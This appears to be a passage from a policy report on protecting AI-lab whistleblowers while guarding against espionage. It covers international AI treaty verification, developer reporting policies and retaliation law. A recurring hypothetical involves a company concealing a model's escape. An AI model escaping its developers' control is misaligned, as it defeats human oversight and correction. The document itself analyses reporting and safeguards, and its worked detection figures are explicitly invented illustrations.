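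In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A later rule could restore the restriction, but the engineer does not need to send weights to report an unfinished evaluation.

The regulations have no general exception for whistleblowers, and they mostly don't apply to published information. Perversely, an engineer who posted a controlled file publicly might therefore argue that the regulations no longer covered it, while one who sent it to a regulator in confidence could not.

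The controls on hacking tools offer a better model. They exempt some technical information that people share to get a security flaw fixed. The Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for confidential safety reports to regulators in allied countries.

### What Europe offers in return

European protection against dismissal covers people whose employment contracts fall under EU law, according to AIWI. A colleague with a French contract could therefore make the same report with much stronger rights than the engineer, who gets only confidentiality and expert attention from the AI Office.

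The Office also welcomes reports about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so the engineer doesn't need to be certain she has found a breach. AIWI expects insiders to use the tool to find out whether a concern is justified. The Office pays no rewards.

The United States has little basis for objecting in principle when Americans report to foreign authorities, since it invites foreigners to report to its own. AIWI notes that 20% of SEC whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the country. If a German engineer can report a German company to the SEC for misleading American investors, a Californian should presumably be able to report an American company to the AI Office for misleading European regulators.

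### Stanley Adams and the vitamin documents

In 1973 Stanley Adams, a Maltese executive at the Swiss drug company Roche, gave the European Commission documents indicating that Roche was keeping vitamin prices artificially high. Switzerland was outside the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, but had a free trade agreement with it. According to *The price of whistle blowing* (2012), the Commission then passed documents containing Adams's name to Roche. Swiss police arrested him and held him in solitary confinement for three months.

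The Commission fined Roche in 1976. On 1 July that year, a Basel court convicted Adams in his absence of economic espionage and gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence, according to a European Parliament committee report. Swiss law made it a crime to give business secrets to a foreign official body, with no exception for a competition regulator.

The committee wanted firm assurances that Switzerland would not prosecute anyone else for revealing breaches of the trade agreement. The agreement's competition rules didn't give Adams that protection. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice ruled that an individual could not challenge the Commission's decision whether to refer a matter to the joint committee that ran the agreement, because that decision was political. In a separate case, the court ordered the Commission to pay half of Adams's losses for failing to protect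 his identity. Gijsenbergh's *From Neglect to Protection* (2021) describes Adams as one of several people who blew the whistle to European institutions decades before the European Parliament agreed to protect whistleblowers in 2019.

Switzerland had accepted competition rules but not that people could report breaches to the Commission. An AI treaty could have the same flaw if it banned dangerous training runs but let each country prosecute anyone who revealed one.

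### Joseph Rotblat's citizen inspectors

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, wanted treaties to protect people like Adams. His *Societal Verification* (1993) argued that cameras, satellites and inspections could never make a ban on nuclear weapons safe by themselves. Catching 90% to 95% of violations might be enough for other weapons, but a government that hid even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail other countries.

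He proposed that citizens report their own governments' violations to an international authority. The treaty would make this a right and a duty, and would require every member state to write both into its national law. A scientist who revealed a secret bomb factory would then be obeying her country's law.

The idea dated from the 1950s, when two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, drafted rules requiring anyone who knew of a violation to report it to United Nations inspectors. They also wanted to reward informants, ban punishing them, and grant them and their families asylum. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved false.

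Rotblat doubted that rewards were wise, because they might encourage false reports. He also worried that a government planning to cheat could discredit the system by flooding it with hoaxes. He suggested that the authority ignore anonymous reports, check each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies.

Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of respondents in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69% of other people. But telling a pollster you would report your government is much easier than doing it when that government can imprison you. Rotblat accepted the general view that reporting would work less well in dictatorships, though he hoped international monitoring offices inside those countries would help.

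Rotblat argued more broadly that people need a loyalty to mankind that goes beyond loyalty to their nation. Such loyalty doesn't distinguish whistleblowers from spies. Rotblat named Mordechai Vanunu, who told a newspaper about Israel's weapons, alongside Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall could have claimed the same loyalty. Rotblat's treaty would separate whistleblowers from spies much better, because it would define what citizens should report and give them a recipient their own country had accepted.

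Governments have not adopted his system. TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a model convention against nuclear weapons that includes citizen reporting and a right of asylum, but the convention is only a proposal.

### Whistleblowers in proposed AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI would also need ways to catch cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs that use more computing than the agreement allows. One method is whistleblowing, and governments would offer whistleblowers anonymous channels, legal support, protection across borders, and money for verified information.

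Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers, like satellites, among the methods a country can use without the suspected country's approval. That may be realistic, but it comes close to describing espionage. If an American agency secretly pays a Chinese engineer for evidence of a hidden data centre, China will call him a spy, even if the agency pays only for verified information. That condition deters lies but doesn't limit what the agency asks him for next.

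*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work as two separate layers of verification. The other four are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, and interviews with staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a government might accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate and cooperate with it, as it never would with espionage.

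In their programme, a developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that managers couldn't identify a whistleblower by a longer visit. An employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about her own work, and could tell the inspectors if they were false. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither side could see her screen.

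This arrangement largely solves Rotblat's problem with anonymous reports. The inspectors know who the employee is and can judge whether she would have the information, while her employer doesn't know what she said. She would receive a reward only if the inspectors could confirm her report independently.

Baker and colleagues also suggest strict limits on what employees pass on. Both sides would agree in advance which kinds of violation employees could describe and which questions inspectors could ask. Employees could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code outside a system designed to keep them confidential. If an inspector pressed an engineer for a training method, she could tell her company that the inspector had broken the rules.

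A country could still cheat with a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be about 95%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed, which would make whistleblowers less useful as the systems became more powerful.

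*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as high and estimates that they could be ready in less than a year. That seems plausible for a hotline and an office, but persuading China and the United States to let their engineers use them could take much longer.

### A draft treaty and its flaw

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs under a coalition led by the United States and China. They note that nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Article X of their draft tries to provide that protection for informants on AI.

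The article would protect anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about a violation or another activity that seriously risks human extinction. Member states could not dismiss, sue, prosecute or imprison that person, and confidentiality agreements that forbade the report would be void. States would also offer asylum and safe travel documents.

To guard against false alarms, a report can't trigger an inspection by itself. The treaty's Executive Council must agree by consensus, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, whether the report behind it was malicious or true.

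The draft is much weaker against spying. It protects reports to "the coalition or a Party", so an OpenAI engineer could take evidence of a violation directly to the Chinese government. Inspectors may pass on only relevant information, but the article sets no such limit for whistleblowers. If the engineer also handed over the training code, he could argue that all of it was information "concerning" the violation.

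The draft also requires the treaty's technical body to share everything it receives, unfiltered, with the United States and China. Another clause requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the draft doesn't explain how it can follow both rules. Taken literally, the sharing rule would require the body to send Beijing a Chinese researcher's report about a secret Chinese project. The drafters could fix this by letting the body remove names and technical secrets before sharing a report, and by requiring whistleblowers to report to the body first.

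Nuclear inspectors already face a version of this problem. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that inspectors checking whether a country has dismantled its weapons might learn how the weapons work and pass that knowledge to a country that has none.

### When is a foreign official a legitimate recipient?

Adams's case and these proposals suggest four conditions under which a country should accept its citizens' reports to foreign officials:

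- **Mandate.** The insider's own country has agreed that these officials may receive this kind of report.
- **Limits.** The insider passes on only what the officials need to investigate, and they may use it only for that.
- **Confidentiality.** The officials protect the company's secrets as well as the insider's name. A spy's handler protects his source too, so protecting only the name isn't enough.
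- **Reciprocity.** The officials' own country accepts the same reports about itself.

The table applies them to five cases, using the same signs as before.

| Disclosure | Mandate | Limits | Confidentiality | Reciprocity | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Californian tells the AI Office which report to demand | ? the company accepted EU rules by selling there, but the US government has not approved such reports | + no documents | + strict policy, unproven in practice | ? the SEC takes tips from Europeans, but there is no agreement | Whistleblowing |
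| Adams gives Roche documents to the Commission | ? Switzerland accepted competition rules but not such reports | ? company documents | − the Commission exposed him | ? no agreed system | Whistleblowing |
| An employee reports a false declaration under the programme of Baker and colleagues | + both countries | + agreed in advance | + secured building | + both countries | Whistleblowing |
| A Chinese engineer secretly tells an American agency about a hidden data centre | − none | ? whatever the agency asks for | ? protects him, perhaps not his employer | − none | Open to dispute |
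| An engineer sells model weights to a foreign ministry | − none | − everything | − the ministry wants the secret for itself | − none | Espionage |

An ordinary spy fails all four conditions. A cleverer one might take a job at a developer, report a genuine violation to the treaty's inspectors and include the developer's training code in the same file. His report would meet the condition on mandate, but including the code would fail the condition on limits. The treaty should therefore protect the report and let prosecutors charge him for disclosing the code.

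The inspectors may also be spies. In 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence agents had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. An engineer who gave those teams an honest report could have been helping a spy agency without knowing it. The treaty therefore needs penalties for inspectors who misuse information, rather than for the insiders who trusted them.

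The Chinese engineer is the hardest case, because the conditions might exclude someone whose warning the world badly needs. If his government is secretly training a dangerous model and has signed no treaty, no foreign official has a mandate to receive his report. China would probably prosecute him whatever he disclosed. But he can still act as a whistleblower if he discloses the data centre's location and evidence of the danger, withholds the model's code, and chooses a recipient who can act on the report. If he then sells the code to a foreign agency, he becomes a spy.

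## How can a company look for spies without punishing whistleblowers?

A frontier developer has to watch its own staff, because a spy with the right access can copy the model weights. But an employee gathering evidence of a danger may also copy files, hide what she is doing and talk to outsiders. A company that fires people for looking suspicious will fire some whistleblowers. It can avoid most of these mistakes by finding out where the information went before it punishes anyone, and by assigning complaints and leak investigations to different people.

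### What security teams look for

Security teams usually start with computer logs. Software learns what is normal for each job and alerts the team when someone does something unusual, such as opening folders their work doesn't require or downloading more in one evening than they usually do in a month. Other common warning signs are files sent to a personal account, hidden contacts with a competitor or a foreign official, unexplained money, and encrypted messages that delete themselves. Many security programmes also treat open resentment of the employer as a warning sign.

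The engineer whose company hid a model's escape would show most of these signs. She reads the company's report to the regulator, which isn't part of her normal work. She copies her logs late at night because she fears somebody will delete them. Her lawyer tells her not to write to him on the company's systems, so she uses Signal and sets the messages to disappear. She has also complained three times, and her manager would call her resentful.

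Some signs are better than others for telling a whistleblower from a spy. Bulk copying is fairly useful because a whistleblower rarely needs thousands of files to support a complaint, although a frightened employee may copy a whole folder. Secret contact with an outsider reveals little until investigators know whether that person is a lawyer or a foreign official, and the use of disappearing messages is even weaker evidence.

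Resentment is the sign of spying most likely to mislead a security team. Resentful employees do sometimes steal secrets, but if the team counts complaints as evidence of resentment, every call to the company hotline makes the caller look more like a spy. A risk score can fairly include threats against the company, but it should never include safety complaints.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, three of whom pass its secrets to a foreign state. A warning sign appears in 90% of the spies and 5% of everyone else. (All numbers in this example are invented.) On average, 2.7 of the three spies will show the sign, along with about 250 of the other 4,997 people. So only about 1% of the people who show the sign are spies.

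The sign still helps, because it raises the chance that a particular person is a spy from 0.06% to 1%. A 1% chance justifies a quick look at the logs but is far too low to justify a dismissal.

Suppose that eight of the 250 innocent people are copying documents in order to report a danger. If the company fired everyone who showed the sign, it would lose all eight whistleblowers, about three for every spy it caught, and 242 people who were neither.

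The table shows how one further piece of evidence would change the odds for someone who already shows the sign.

| Further evidence | Share of spies who show it | Share of the 250 others who show it | Chance that the person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier internal report about the danger that the files reveal | 2% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Messages that delete themselves | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| Far more files than any complaint or work task needs | 60% | 6% | 10% |
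| A hidden payment from a foreign state body | 40% | 0.4% | 52% |
| Proof that the files reached a foreign ministry | 50% | 0.1% | 84% |

The strongest evidence that an insider is a spy is who received the information and whether the insider was paid for it, because there is rarely an innocent explanation for a suspicious recipient or a payment. The use of disappearing messages is very weak evidence of spying.

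An earlier internal report makes it much more likely that a person with the warning sign is a whistleblower, though it barely changes the chance that they are a spy, which was already low. If 80% of the eight whistleblowers had already reported a concern inside the company, and only 2% of everyone else had, then 57% of the people with both the warning sign and an earlier report would be whistleblowers, up from 3%. An earlier report should therefore change how investigators treat the person, but it shouldn't end the investigation, because a spy could file one as cover.

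When someone shows several signs, a team can multiply these effects only if the signs are independent. The engineer's disappearing messages, personal phone and silence at work all follow from one conversation with her lawyer. Counting them separately would make her look far guiltier than she is.

A company can start with its own logs, which often show where a file went, without opening anyone's private messages. OpenAI asked three researchers it later fired to unlock their personal phones, which may hold a lawyer's advice or a draft report to a regulator. A search aimed at one act is usually less intrusive. For example, after OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room, a new camera there allegedly filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the Los Angeles Times. Alfozan denies the charge against him.

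Limiting access also helps. Suppose only 200 of the 5,000 staff can reach the model weights, and one of them is a spy. If the team checks only those 200 for the same warning sign, it will flag about ten innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is a spy rises to 8%. The team would miss the other two spies, but those two can't copy the weights.

### How five developers handle reports

OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic publishes one for breaches of its safety framework and keeps a broader policy internal. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish no full policy, though Google and Meta describe some reporting channels in their codes of conduct.

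The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, marked each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave no marks where it had no information. The entries on OpenAI also draw on the text of its policy.

| Company | Channels | Anonymity | Outside recipients | Appeal | Average score |
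|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several, including an outside provider's reporting tool | Yes, and investigators can write back | Regulators and AI safety bodies; no protection found for going to the press | None found | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Several, by its own account | No marks for a two-way anonymous channel | Regulators, AI safety bodies and, as a last resort, the press, by its own account | Half marks | 5.6 |
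| OpenAI | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators and a hotline | Yes, and investigators can write back | Government bodies, including Congress; the press only where EU law protects it | None found | 5.4 |
| Meta | Several, including an outside provider's hotline | No marks for a two-way anonymous channel | Regulators; no protection found for going to the press | None found | 4.7 |
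| xAI | Several, by its own account | No marks for a two-way anonymous channel | Government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety | None found | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three companies mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI no marks for two-way anonymous reporting, but under OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026, the company can exchange messages with people who report anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line (OpenAI, 2026). Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google DeepMind's score depends largely on its own survey answers, which outsiders can't compare with a published policy.

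Companies may also have received low marks for anonymity because they haven't described their channels publicly. SB 53 has required large developers to give some safety staff an anonymous channel since January 2026, so a company with no marks may still have one.

Google DeepMind was the only one of the five to get full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. Yet Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported in November that DeepMind's London employees were growing frustrated with legal restrictions on what they could say. Both could be true, because a policy may protect a last-resort disclosure about a serious danger and still forbid most public comment. But employees need to know which disclosures are allowed, and the public can't check that for them.

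OpenAI's policy is more generous than California law in one respect. It protects staff who report a safety concern to an outside authority in good faith, even if the danger involves no lawbreaking and could never kill 50 people. They don't have to tell OpenAI first. But the policy is an employer's promise, which may be harder to enforce in court than a statute.

The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the answer "Full" but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The note describes the policy much more accurately than "Full" does.

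OpenAI's security investigators can also receive reports of misconduct, and its security team can investigate them. The company's list of misconduct includes leaking to the media, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents outside its computer systems unless the law protects the employee. So someone who reports that her manager deliberately skipped a required test could end up talking to the team that is looking for a leaker. She can avoid this by going to Compliance, which manages the Integrity Line and reviews AI safety concerns, but she has to know that the choice matters.

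OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get a less formal review, in which the compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. This is a sensible way to settle a technical disagreement, but it works less well if the people making the decision are hiding the danger.

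The policy Anthropic published in December 2025 sent reports to the executive in charge of its safety framework, or to the company's president if they concerned that executive, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A February 2026 revision added more channels and let staff ask informally about possible breaches. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a similar procedure for AI risks. Every report would ultimately reach its chief AI officer, among others, so Meta will need another route for reports that accuse him.

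The institute also marked Meta down because its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements did not state an exception for safety disclosures. Meta has enforced one such agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who published a critical memoir. An arbitrator's emergency order forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and each breach costs her $50,000. Employees who follow her case may reasonably doubt that Meta would welcome criticism from them.

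### Do AI staff trust these channels?

There is little good evidence on how a company can look for spies without punishing whistleblowers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. It is hard to rely on this figure without a clear account of how many people took part and where they worked. It also covers only meetings, and someone who keeps quiet in a meeting may write to the head of safety afterwards.

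AIWI has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, with questions about what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know about. It was still collecting answers in June 2026. The survey is anonymous and every question is optional, which should encourage frank answers, but people with a grievance may be more likely to take part.

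The companies could measure trust themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of a company's staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the five companies include no such result. It also gave none of the five any marks for tracking how many reports they receive, how often retaliation follows, and whether those who reported were satisfied.

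Figures from securities cases give employees some reason to worry about reporting internally. AIWI notes that 75% of people in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, while 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. These figures describe different groups, so the true difference in risk is unknown. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Some difference is inevitable, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

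### When a company had two reasons for a dismissal

Suppose a tester tells the California Attorney General that his company skipped a safety test. A week later, security staff find that he has used Signal to discuss work with an outside evaluator, against company rules. The company fires him, citing the rule violation, but he says it fired him because of the report. Both may have influenced the decision.

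Many American whistleblower laws sort out such cases in two steps:

1. The employee must show that his protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
2. If he succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. This is a much higher standard than showing that it probably would have.

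California applies these steps to section 1102.5 and to SB 53. Congress has used them for railway workers, food workers, and people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the two industry-specific statutes that cover railway and food workers.

The leading case on the first step is *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports, which securities rules required him to write independently. UBS fired him soon after and said it was cutting jobs for financial reasons. A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required him to prove that UBS intended to retaliate.

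The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the employee must prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt hostile towards him. An employer that moved someone because of his report would still break the law, even if it sincerely believed he would be happier elsewhere. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict in Murray's case again, because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision, a definition the appeals court considered too loose.

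A security team may bear a whistleblower no ill will, but good intentions don't defeat a retaliation claim. If a company takes a researcher off an important project because her report to a regulator makes it worry about leaks, then to defeat her claim it needs strong evidence that it would have moved her without the report.

In the tester's case, the best evidence would be how the company treated other people who used Signal in the same way. If it had fired two people for that the year before, it would probably win. It also matters whether anyone involved in the dismissal knew about the report, because otherwise the report could hardly have contributed to it.

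Sayidali and colleagues cite the January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

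The two-step test is a little more favorable to an employee in her position than that suggests, because she would only have to prove that her warnings contributed to the action against her. She might have more trouble showing that the test applies, since her objections might not count as protected disclosures under section 1102.5 if she did not reasonably suspect that the feature would break a law.

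A company may also discover misconduct only after it has fired someone. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, a woman had copied confidential company documents to protect herself in case she lost her job. Her employer found out only during her lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the discovery could reduce what she recovered but not defeat her claim, because the employer couldn't have fired her for something it didn't know about. A court could rule the same way against an AI company that fires a whistleblower and then searches his laptop for a better reason.

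### Safeguards and what they cost

A company should have one team receive complaints and another investigate leaks, and the first should not tell the second who has complained. This also protects the company, because investigators who don't know about a complaint can't easily retaliate for it. But a manager who resents a complaint could still report the employee's use of Signal to the investigators, so the company should record who asked for each investigation.

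Complete separation creates another problem, because security staff who don't know that the engineer complained about the hidden escape may treat her copied logs as theft. Somebody has to see both the complaints and the security investigations, and that person should review every case before investigators interview anyone or ask for a phone. The review should cover every case because if the reviewer asked questions only about people who had complained, each question would reveal a complaint.

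Protecting whistleblowers somewhat delays action against a suspected spy. Most of the harm from that delay arises because the suspect can still reach valuable files, and the company can suspend that access immediately while it keeps paying the suspect. Suspension can also be a punishment, so it should be brief and cover only the files at risk.

A company should tell a dismissed employee in writing which rule it thinks he broke, roughly when, and through what kind of conduct. Security teams worry that this will teach spies how to avoid detection, so the company can leave out how it found the evidence. For example, it might write that the employee sent a design document to an outside researcher in August without permission, but not mention the software that detected this. Prosecutors may also want silence while they prepare a case, and the company can temporarily delay giving its reasons if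 they ask.

Written reasons also commit the company to one explanation. Its lawyers may dislike that, but the company will need a consistent explanation if it has to prove that it would have fired someone even without their whistleblowing.

**Advance clearance.** Employees should be able to ask whether they may share a particular document with an outside researcher, and get a written answer within a few days. This adds little security risk, because a spy won't ask. The main danger is that managers will refuse every request or learn who is unhappy. Employees should therefore never need clearance to share documents with lawyers, regulators or law enforcement, and someone outside the employee's team should answer requests.

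Clearance could also help catch spies. If staff no longer have to hide ordinary conversations with outsiders, fewer innocent people will show warning signs. If the share of innocent staff who show the sign in the invented company fell from 5% to 1%, the team would have about 50 false alarms instead of 250, and the chance that a person with the sign is a spy would rise from 1% to 5%.

An outside reviewer, such as a retired judge or a specialist lawyer, could examine cases and hear appeals. The Future of Life Institute found no independently certified whistleblowing system at any of the five companies, and it gave only Google DeepMind any marks for appeals. A reviewer would be one more person who could leak secrets, but she could read the evidence at the company's offices and would rarely need to see code or weights.

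Her independence is harder to secure, because the company pays her and may not renew her contract if she often rules against it. A fixed term of several years would help, especially if only the board could appoint or remove her. She should have the power to delay a dismissal but not to restore access to sensitive files. Wrongly delaying a spy's dismissal by two weeks costs the company two weeks' salary, while wrongly restoring his access could let him steal the model.
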